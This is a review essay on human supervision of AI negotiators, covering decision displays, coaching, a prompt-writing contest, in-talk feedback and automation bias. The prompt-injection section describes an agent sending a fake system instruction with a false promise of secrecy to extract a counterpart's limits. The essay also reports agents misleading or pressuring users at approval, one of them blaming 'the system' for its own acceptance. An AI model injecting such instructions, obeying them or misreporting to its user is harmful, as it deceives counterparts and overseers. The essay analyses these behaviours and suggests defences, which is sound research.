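|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| After he proposes option 4 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| After he proposes option 5 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 43% | 43% | 5% | 1% |

The full rule also reduces the 0.8 if the landlord's offers have been erratic, and marks down options outside the range he has proposed so far, more heavily if his offers are close together. The program then shades in green the options that seem acceptable to him and give the tenant enough points, using a brighter green for the most promising. A bar narrows as the likely range of agreement shrinks, and turns from red to green as that range becomes better for the tenant.

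The rule treats whatever the landlord asks for as a sign of what he will accept. But a landlord who asks for option 1 three times may be willing to accept option 4. The display would settle on option 1 and the tenant might give up too early, so a stubborn or bluffing landlord could use the display against her. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai did not test it against a deceptive counterpart.

Without the display, people earned about the same share of their possible points with three issues as with one. Their share fell by 1.12 standard deviations between three issues and five, and by another 0.97 between five and seven. The decline could begin at four issues, which the researchers didn't test. With the display, the falls were 0.18 and 0.23, too small to distinguish from chance with 32 people, so the display appears to have prevented most of the decline. It also brought agreements closer to the efficient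 ones, by an average of 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.9 with five, 5.5 with three and almost nothing with one.

The limit on rounds may explain part of the decline. With seven issues and no display, people tended to converge on a deal between rounds 12 and 15, just before the negotiation would have ended. Some of them may have given in because they were running out of rounds, even if they had kept track of everything. With the display, people converged between rounds 10 and 13.

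The order of the sessions is a bigger problem, because participants had already negotiated four times with the same landlord before they saw the display. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who had used the display could not forget what it had taught them. But a second group that negotiated eight times without help would have shown how much people improve with practice. Practice might also explain why the gains were larger with more issues, since there is little to learn about negotiating just one.

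Some of the published statistics also look wrong. In the main results table, the figures for how confident people felt and how much time pressure they felt are identical to two decimal places in all three tests. The researchers write in their results that the display made chats shorter, but in their discussion that it made them longer. They have published their data, so others can check.

The paper does not report how often participants looked at the display. Participants with the display started typing sooner after each message from the landlord. The display may have saved them some thinking, though practice could also have made them start sooner.

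The experiment also left out one of the main difficulties of bargaining over several issues, because each option was worth the same to the tenant whatever she got on the other issues. The director in the lease example, by contrast, would accept seven years with a break clause but refuse seven years without one, and a grid that treats each issue separately can't show that preference.

### Coaching before or after the talks

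Live help competes with the negotiation for the negotiator's attention. She can study at her own pace before or after the talks, but a coach can't respond at those times to what the counterpart has just said.

Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, tested coaching between two negotiations. In the first, 374 people tried to buy a used car from a GPT-4 seller, and in the second they bargained without help over the price of a summer sublet. After the first negotiation, one group received feedback from ACE, a system that looks for eight mistakes business school instructors teach students to avoid, such as setting an unrealistic target or making an offer without giving a reason. ACE explained each mistake and, for mistakes in the chat, rewrote the message. A second group received general AI feedback, using a method that had improved language models' bargaining, and a third received none.

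The groups paid almost the same for the car. For the sublet, the ACE group paid $7,528 on average, the general feedback group $7,751 and the group without feedback $7,827. ACE saved people about 4% compared with no feedback. The general feedback made no significant difference.

People in this experiment could apply what they had learned to a new situation without the machine. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their sellers bargained better after the hints stopped, and sellers who copy sample sentences may not learn much from them.

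ACE's success seems at odds with the failure of the fixed tips in the 2019 experiment. One difference is that Shea and colleagues gave people feedback on their own mistakes, whereas every seller in 2019 saw the same tips. The tips may also have been poor. One was not to name a price before the buyer did, but ACE counts not making the first offer as a mistake. So the 2019 experiment shows only that live hints worked better than four particular tips, not that advice during the talks is better than advice beforehand.

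In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) studied coaching before a negotiation. They had 267 people prepare to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. About half used Trucey, an AI coach that gives advice in stages and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. A quarter used ChatGPT, and the rest read a handbook with the same negotiation content as Trucey. No negotiation followed, so the results show only how ready people felt.

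On a five-point scale, fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 with Trucey and by 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. The difference between Trucey and the handbook was negligible, and the one between Trucey and ChatGPT fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (t = 1.8). People's sense of empowerment rose by 0.04 with each of the AI systems and by 0.26 with the handbook, a significantly larger gain than Trucey's. Users also found the handbook easier to use than Trucey.

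Duddu and colleagues then interviewed 15 other people, who liked being able to rehearse but found the AI advice wordy and scattered over many messages, whereas they could read through the handbook and go back to any part of it. If people find it tiring to piece together advice from a chat when they have plenty of time, they will probably find it harder with a landlord waiting for an answer. This is a reason to prefer a display that a negotiator can take in at a glance, although no experiment here compared a display with a chat window during live talks.

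### Who takes the help, and for how long

In the NegoAI podcast episode *How Training Reduces Friction and Improves AI Adoption*, Professor Remi Smolinski recalled offering contestants in a negotiation competition free use of an AI assistant. Some declined, saying that they were experts who had come to test themselves and didn't need support from a machine they didn't understand. Smolinski gave no figures, and refusing help is reasonable in a contest of skill. He wondered whether training sessions would have persuaded more contestants to accept, which fits the experience of the untrained engineers with the Pocket Negotiator.

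A field trial on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, could show how people use AI help with real sellers. According to the registration, Deng (2026), *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 100 buyers were to contact the sellers of 2,000 items, with 500 items in each of four conditions:

- The buyer bargains alone.
- The buyer receives information from an AI system.
- The buyer also receives messages from the system and sends them unedited.
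- The buyer also receives messages from the system and can edit them.

Comparing the last two conditions would measure the effect of the human filter directly, which the chip-trading experiment could not do. Deng planned to finish by 31 May 2026, but the registration contains only the design. Every buyer bargains in all four conditions, so if buyers learn good arguments from the AI system and reuse them when they bargain alone, the differences between conditions will look smaller than they are.

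In the completed experiments, people made most use of help that was in front of them when they had to act. Students clicked on the Pocket Negotiator's graph three times as often as they asked for a suggestion, and sellers copied sentences that appeared beside the chat. Using help this way saves attention and works well when the help is good, but people who copy suggestions without much thought might copy bad ones too. None of these experiments tested whether people would notice deliberately bad advice.

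The negotiations were also short. The job negotiation normally had ten rounds, the chats between buyers and sellers averaged eight turns, and the rental negotiations lasted 15 minutes at most. The director would forget more over a two-week lease negotiation, so a record of past offers might help her more than it helped these participants, though she might stop looking at it after a few days.

A display that suits a 15-minute negotiation may also adapt too slowly for a long one, because the rule in the rental experiment gives old offers as much weight as new ones. Suppose the landlord proposes option 1 three times, then starts refinancing and proposes option 5. Even without the extra penalty for options outside his earlier range, the program would rate option 1 as 64 times more likely to suit him than option 5. The director would do better to ignore the display and ask him what had changed.

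The participants had little to lose. The computer science students earned a bonus point on their course, and the tenants could earn up to $30 extra. Even in the Xianyu trial, a lower quote from the seller counts as a success whether or not the buyer then buys. People may check a suggestion more carefully when £95,000 a year depends on it, but they may also be too anxious to take in a seven-row grid.

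## Experiments in which people instruct or correct an AI negotiator

In the experiments with hints and displays, a person did the bargaining and the AI system helped her. When the AI system bargains as her delegate, the supervisor can influence the talks only through what she tells it. She can instruct it before the talks, criticise it between negotiations, guide it during training, or answer and correct it while it bargains. Researchers have mostly studied real people giving instructions before the talks, and have used simulated supervisors to study feedback during them.

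### A competition between prompts

In 2025, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran a contest in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. A prompt is the set of instructions a language model receives before it starts work. The entrants did not bargain themselves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyses 180,098 negotiations between the agents that followed their prompts.

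Participants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, where they could set their own agents against each other. They then submitted an agent for the sale of a used table, a scenario they hadn't seen, and received feedback on how it had done. After five more days of practice, they submitted a final version. The final agents bargained with one another over only the price of a chair, and over a rental contract and a job contract that each had several issues to trade off.

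Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterpart was and how few turns they needed. The counterpart was another language model, so the satisfaction ratings came from a model. In a separate check, such ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings.

The researchers also had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm about one's own). Warmer agents claimed more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied, mainly because they reached more deals. In the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but reached deals less often.

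In a hypothetical example, a cold agent that earns 60 points per deal and reaches a deal 70% of the time averages 42 points per negotiation. A warm agent that earns 50 points per deal and reaches one 90% of the time averages 45. These averages count a failed negotiation as zero. With a fallback worth 20 points, the cold agent averages 48 and the warm one 47, so a supervisor with a good fallback may prefer the cold prompt.

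MIT Sloan (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, but its counterparts walked away so often that it had trouble claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well for itself and its counterparts.

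The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so the link between warmth and results is only a correlation. People who wrote warm prompts may also have known more about negotiation or written clearer instructions. A better test would add warm language to half the copies of a single prompt. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with cold treatment. The landlord in the lease example has another applicant, so he could leave if treated coldly.

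The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared thoroughly before each negotiation. Its author told the model to write out its reasoning step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The preparation had five steps:

1. Clarify its role, rank its goals and consider what they imply for the talks.
2. Work out how much each item under negotiation is worth.
3. Set an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away, and find market facts to support them.
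4. Estimate the counterpart's priorities and what each side knows that the other doesn't.
5. Compare several strategies and choose tactics for different situations.

The prompt also told the model to hide this reasoning from the counterpart. NegoMate earned the most points of any agent in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and had the second most satisfied counterparts.

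We can't tell from a single winner which of these steps helped. Many newer models also reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so the same prompt might help less today. The prompt is also a very different kind of instruction from the director's mandate. The entrants didn't know the final scenarios, so they could teach an agent only how to bargain in general. The director may know little about bargaining technique, but she knows facts about her own situation, such as that her biggest client might leave.

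It is also hard to tell how much any entrant gained by revising their prompts, because the final round used different scenarios from the earlier ones and the other entrants had revised their prompts too.

### Prompt injection by a counterpart

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the counterpart's messages as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. In a prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by writing a message that the model treats as an instruction. An entry called "Inject+Voss" used this technique to find out the most its counterparts would concede.

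The agent sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The agent falsely promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". If the counterpart later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question that the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends.

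Suppose the landlord's agent did this to the practice's AI system while they were discussing a plain five-year lease. The agent might learn that the director's limit was £96,000 and refuse anything lower. The practice would then pay £4,000 a year more than under the equal split at £92,000.

Inject+Voss was one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. Each negotiation in the competition was a one-off, so counterparts could not retaliate later. A landlord who expects to deal with a tenant only once might also accept leaving the tenant dissatisfied in exchange for better terms.

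The supervisor's right to approve the final deal offers little protection. She would see a rent of £96,000, which is within her mandate, and wouldn't know why the landlord had held out for it. To prevent the leak, she would have to read his message before her system answered it, and the system may answer within seconds.

Another defence is to keep the real limit out of the prompt. The director could authorise the system to settle at up to £92,000 and tell it to ask her about anything higher. The system then can't reveal her real limit, because it doesn't have it. The formulas for valuing questions leave out this benefit of live feedback. The defence has the usual drawbacks, since she has to be available and the landlord may guess that she will raise the limit. The competition couldn't test it, because no supervisor took part in the negotiations.

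### How much depends on who writes the prompt

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) set up an experimental market where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person in the same setting. They found no sign of outcomes becoming more alike, which one might expect since a few language models could end up doing much of the world's bargaining.

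The researchers also paired the agents with different counterparts. An agent that does well against many counterparts probably has better instructions, while success against only one may be luck. The results depended systematically on who had written the instructions, and this mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, often more. Qian and colleagues conclude that differences between people carry over into the negotiation through the prompts they write.

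Imas and colleagues call the ability to give an agent instructions that match one's own goals "machine fluency". According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), this ability varies significantly between people, and personal characteristics predict it. They suggest it could become a new source of inequality. They also warn of "specification hazard", which seems to mean the risk that an agent follows instructions that don't express what its user wants.

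The director's five-year limit is an example of such a failure. More fluency with machines wouldn't have prevented it, because she didn't know about the landlord's refinancing, but a more fluent director might have added the instruction "tell me if he wants a longer lease".

A bad prompt does more damage when a company reuses it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets companies bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to deal with one by one, so systematic errors grow along with the gains. A supermarket's bad prompt might do harm in thousands of contracts, rather than just once as in the director's case.

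Live feedback could reduce the differences between people, because someone who wrote a poor prompt might still recognise a poor offer. It could also increase them if people who struggle to explain their goals in advance also struggle to explain them during the talks. To find out, researchers would have to let the people who wrote the prompts step in during the talks as well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* used real goods to explore a separate question, how much the strength of the model matters.

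### Suggestions between rounds

The MIT entrants could revise their prompts after seeing how their agents had done. In an earlier paper, *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI suggestions at this stage. The models they used are long out of date, but the design of their experiment is still instructive.

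A seller and a buyer, both language models, haggled over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After the game, another copy of the seller's model read the conversation and gave the seller three suggestions. The seller then bargained again with the old conversation and the suggestions in its prompt, while the buyer started afresh. In the version with human feedback, the researchers wrote ten suggestions in advance and gave the seller three at random. They ran 500 games to compare prices before and after the suggestions.

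| Seller's model | Average price before | After human suggestions | After AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

Across the three models, the human suggestions raised the price by an average of $1.22 and the AI suggestions by $1.20. This was a poor test of human judgement, because nobody read a conversation before choosing the suggestions for it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate human feedback, but say it would have been impractical for people to write suggestions for 1,500 games.

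The AI critic had read each conversation, yet its advice did no better than generic tips drawn at random. Perhaps the details of a conversation matter little when two parties haggle over a balloon, or perhaps the critic used them poorly. Some of its advice also didn't suit text negotiation. One critic recommended silence, so the buyer began its next message with the word "pause".

The table also doesn't include a second round played without suggestions. In the new round, the seller could reread its first negotiation, and in one published example it committed to beating its previous price. Rereading it might alone have produced some of the gain seen with both kinds of feedback.

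When Fu and colleagues extended the game to five rounds, sellers got higher prices, but more of their negotiations ended without a deal. If the balloon is worth $10 to the seller, raising the price from $16 to $17 increases the seller's average profit only if it loses fewer than one deal in seven. Models also differed in how well they used feedback. After one round of AI suggestions, the two weaker models paid $0.20 and $0.50 less as buyers, while the two stronger ones paid $1.20 and $3.00 less.

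Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between human and AI suggestions with current models. A person who read and criticised each conversation might do much better than the tips from 2023, but current AI critics are also far more capable. The finding may also not apply to human negotiators, since general AI feedback made no significant difference to the people Shea and colleagues coached.

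Feedback between rounds is most useful to someone who negotiates repeatedly. The director has only one lease to sign, but she could let her system rehearse against a simulated landlord and correct it before the real talks. The MIT entrants did something similar with the lamp. A rehearsal would help only as far as the simulated landlord resembled the real one, who has plans she doesn't know about.

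### Questions to an expert during training

An AI negotiator may need guidance most in unfamiliar situations. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) had a program identify these situations during training and ask an expert how to respond.

In their game, two agents divide books, hats and balls, and each agent has private values for them. The agents choose among five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of writing sentences. In the usual training method, one agent learns by trial and error against a practice partner that imitates human negotiators and never changes. The learner soon tries moves that are rare in the human examples, so the partner has little to base its responses on. If the partner gives in when the learner repeats an unfair proposal, training teaches the learner to badger.

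Kwon and colleagues let the partner improve as well. After a batch of negotiations, the program looks up how likely the partner thought each of the learner's moves was. The novelty score of a negotiation depends on its most surprising move:

*s* = the lowest value of log *p*(*x*) among the learner's moves *x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the partner assigned to move *x*, given everything before it. Suppose the partner assigned the learner's moves in one negotiation probabilities of 60%, 30% and 2%. The score is log 0.02, or about −3.9. In another negotiation, the probabilities were 40%, 30% and 20%, so the score is log 0.2, or about −1.6. A lower score means a more surprising negotiation, so the program would send the first one to the expert before the second.

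The expert takes over the partner's side and finishes the negotiation. If the learner has been badgering, the expert may refuse or end the talks. The partner then trains on the expert's responses, so badgering stops working and the learner has to find a better tactic.

The expert was another program, which Kwon and colleagues had trained on a full set of human negotiations. The other agents started with a less varied selection. The researchers hope to use people as the experts eventually, and don't think they would need to be skilled negotiators. Since a response takes less than a minute, the researchers estimate 50 people could supply 500 responses in ten minutes.

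The agent trained with this method did better for itself than agents whose training relied wholly or partly on imitation, and it reached more agreements and more Pareto-efficient deals than an agent that learned by trial and error against a fixed partner. The same pattern appeared when 101 people negotiated against the agents, although even the expert did worse than its human opponents. The gain in cooperation was modest. In simulations, the agent reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for the trial-and-error agent and 7% for the agent that only imitated people.

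An AI delegate could use a similar rule to decide when to consult its supervisor during the talks. If the practice's system predicted that the landlord would reply with another figure and he instead mentioned his refinancing, the message would count as surprising and the system could ask the director about it. But the same rule might also lead it to ask her about a story from his holiday. The value-of-information rule would prevent that question because no answer could change the next offer, but using this rule requires the system to predict what she might answer.

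Kwon and colleagues could also rank the negotiations after they had ended. A live system could compare each message only with earlier ones when deciding whether the message was strange enough to justify interrupting the director.

### Answers and corrections during the talks

No published experiment seems to have had a real person correct a language model while it negotiated for them. In the chip-trading game of Zhu and colleagues, players could edit an advisor's offers but could not instruct the delegate. The closest is the experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which simulated users could not interrupt and could correct a mistake only if the agent consulted them or asked them to approve the deal.

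Users who took part throughout the negotiation raised earnings by about 6.7 percentage points more than users who took part only in the opening consultation. This is probably the most direct estimate of how much feedback during bargaining adds to a good briefing, but the users were simulated.

Pan and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, using four of their eight models, to find out what produced the gain. The gains in these tests were larger than in the main experiment, apparently because the tests covered only some of the games.

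| Role of the user | Gain in earnings over having no user | Negotiations in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Full participation | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| Opening consultation, then stock replies | 18.6% | 9.7% |
| Stock replies only | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| Full participation, but no approval of the deal | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Full participation, and the user can read the talks | 22.2% | 13.9% |
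| Full participation, and the agent knows the user's preferences from the start | 24.2% | 15.8% |

These results count against the idea that agents earned more because a user might refuse the deal, since most of the gain remained when users had no right to refuse. They also count against the idea that agents benefited from learning the user's preferences, because agents that already knew them gained just as much from having a user.

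In the main experiment, agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers, against 2.9 for agents without one. They generally conceded in smaller steps and in some games opened with more extreme demands. The users may simply have encouraged them to hold out for longer. If so, a mandate to open high and concede slowly might achieve some of the same gain without live feedback. Pan and colleagues did not test such a mandate.

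Agents misled or pressured their users about three times as often when they had to get the users' approval for the deal. Pan and colleagues point out that asking for approval is a key moment for the agent to report on the deal, and therefore also an opportunity to report falsely. A false report at that point is especially harmful to a supervisor because she is about to make her decision.

Letting users read the talks didn't make the agents more honest. In one negotiation, where the user sent only stock replies, the agent promised to make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal, then blamed "the system". A user with a transcript could have seen that the agent, not the system, had accepted the proposal, and could then have refused to approve the deal.

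The benefit also depended on the agent and the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19.0% more with a user, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more, an increase that could be due to chance. In a negotiation over an engineer's pay, Claude Sonnet 5 earned 22.9% less with a user. When Pan and colleagues tried different models as the user, GPT-5.6 Terra helped agents more than Claude Sonnet 5 did at dividing $100 (24.9% against 10.8%), but less at selling a bicycle (14.8% against 19.8%), so the same supervisor may be much less useful in one negotiation than in another.

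Real supervisors take longer to answer than these simulated users, forget what they said earlier and may misunderstand an offer. But they can also learn something new during the talks, such as that a client has just given notice, and tell the agent. The simulated users couldn't do this because they had all their private information from the start.

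## Experiments on checking machine advice under time pressure

A supervisor who approves, edits or rejects an AI system's offers can help only if she can tell good offers from bad ones. This ability is hard to measure in a negotiation, where nobody knows for certain which offer was best. Researchers in other fields have measured it with tasks that have known answers, such as identifying birds or spotting fake hotel reviews. In some of these experiments, people had only seconds to decide.

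### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

The researchers compared each pair with the person alone, and also with whichever partner did better alone. The second test is harder. If a person scores 70%, a machine 90% and the pair 80%, the pair has done better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative figure means the pair did worse.

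| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creating something such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when the person is stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
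| Same, when the AI is stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average whichever of the two was better, the person or the AI, would have done better alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference in results between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. Negotiating involves both, since putting together a lease package is a creative task and approving one is a choice.

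Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, as a supervisor with an advisor does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments that used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

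Some arithmetic shows what a checker has to achieve. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *a* the share of its right answers that she accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with right ones. The pair's accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and it is higher than the machine's only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 90% of the time and she wrongly overrules 5% of its good answers, she must correct more than 45% of its bad ones to improve on it. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel task, they must have overruled more than 5% of its right answers. The better the machine gets, the harder it is for a checker to add anything, and today's models are much better than most of those in the meta-analysis.

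The chip-trading results of Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern, since groups with the advisor scored barely higher than people alone and lower than the model alone.

The comparison with the better partner is a little unfair to pairs, though, because the better partner is chosen after the results are in. When the two partners are about equally good, luck raises the standard the pair has to meet. A supervisor doesn't know in advance who would have done better. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average of −0.23 poorly predicts the result for any particular task. Neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference.

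### Sixty seconds for each puzzle

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) write in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that most research on AI advice has left out time pressure. They asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of rules, one of which linked thirst, bloating, a migraine and low blood pressure to tranquillisers. The screen showed everything a participant needed to find the answer.

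The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine earned one point and a second-best one earned half a point, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 points per puzzle. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the conditions had a clock that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, the same as a turn in the chip-trading game, but people could go over the limit. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

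| | Score without clock | Score with clock | Seconds without clock | Seconds with clock | Poor advice followed without clock | Poor advice followed with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure made people significantly more likely to follow poor advice, including recommendations of the second-best medicine. Their scores hardly fell, partly because most of the advice was good.

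Time pressure also made the advice more useful. Advice shown first raised the average score by 0.11 without time pressure and by 0.23 with it, because people who had to hurry without advice scored poorly. The groups without advice were smaller, so these gains are rough estimates. A hurried supervisor may therefore need the advice more, even while checking it less well.

Pairs working under time pressure even beat the AI's 0.70. One likely reason is that the AI gave an intermediate symptom as its explanation, which people could quickly check against the rules. But if an advisor tells the lease director that the landlord will accept £95,000, she has no rule on the screen to check that claim against.

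People who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. In an exploratory analysis, the half of participants who followed more poor advice scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first, and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half gained little from answering first. An AI system could therefore use its supervisor's earlier responses to decide whether to ask for her own figure before showing its draft.

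An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that people can keep hurrying after the time pressure is gone. The researchers switched a clock on and off every five minutes. People who saw the advice first averaged 48 seconds per puzzle even when the clock was off, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who never had a clock. The two groups were different people but came from the same recruitment site and did the same task. A director who has rushed through ten routine messages may give the eleventh no more attention, even if it contains a seven-year commitment.

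Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were less likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had less time to consider it. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities, first alone and then with an AI suggestion, and the researchers varied the time for each stage separately.

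The two results are compatible if people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have. People who see the advice first then keep the machine's answer, while those who have already answered tend to keep their own. This doesn't explain everything, since Swaroop and colleagues found that even people who answered first followed slightly more poor advice under time pressure. But the time pressure in that study applied to both stages, so it may have weakened people's first answers too. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment in which average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, while confidence barely changed. The paper presents this comparison only as a tentative sign that time stress increases reliance.

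For a lease negotiator, the easiest precaution is to write down her own offer before she reads the system's draft. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer when they answered before seeing the advice, but they followed 44% of the poor advice instead of 59%.

### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may make errors harder to notice. Shaw and Nave tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave right or wrong answers. People consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

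In the first experiment, the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, it would raise accuracy overall if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when they had made a mistake.

The second experiment added time pressure. Correct advice from the assistant made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, but wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the pressure. In the third experiment, paying people for each right answer and giving them feedback on mistakes did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical use of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". So extra time may not be enough to make someone check advice carefully.

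In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answers without sources or explanations agreed with 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and they warn that the result probably doesn't apply to other questions.

In some negotiations, too, bad offers may sound more natural than good ones. In the lease, splitting the difference on rent sounds fairer than the seven-year package, although both sides would do better with the package. In such cases, a supervisor who relies on what sounds right may do worse than one who approves everything.

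Giving the supervisor reasons for the machine's advice doesn't necessarily help her. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model led people to rely on its predictions more, but much of the increase came from cases in which the predictions were wrong. People's overall accuracy did not change, which agrees with the meta-analysis's finding that explanations made no significant difference.

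A supervisor sometimes needs to admit that she doesn't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. When they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions and got fewer right. Paying people for accuracy made them follow the AI less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI advice. In the lease negotiation, saying "I don't know" might mean asking the landlord why he wants a longer term. An advisor that always supplies a finished offer could discourage the director from asking, even though her best package depends on his answer.

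Unlike these tasks, which all had a right answer, the one in Jiayin Zhi's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) was open-ended. As Claire Fu explains in an article for the University of Chicago, people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. They could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all. People who had the model from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but those who got it late or not at all did better when they had 30.

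Zhi's logs may explain why. Given extra time, people who had the model from the start added very few arguments beyond the model's own, while people who started alone added many more. A director with two weeks to negotiate might therefore do better to sketch a package before she sees the system's suggestions, while one with an hour should probably read them first.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

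Military accidents show that people can fail both by relying too much on a machine and by wrongly overruling it. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles, which operators tended to leave on their automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after overruling their combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

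The first failure is automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a founding experiment on it that used a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments alone, while others also had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to report (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that accurate instruments contradicted (errors of commission).

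A negotiator can make both errors. The director makes an error of commission if she approves a rent that is too high according to the market data in front of her. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't check the landlord's latest draft and so misses that he has dropped the break clause, which the system never mentioned. An approval button can prevent only the first kind of error, because it draws her attention to what the system shows her.

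The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error, algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied how people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm in *Algorithm Aversion*. People were especially likely to avoid the algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

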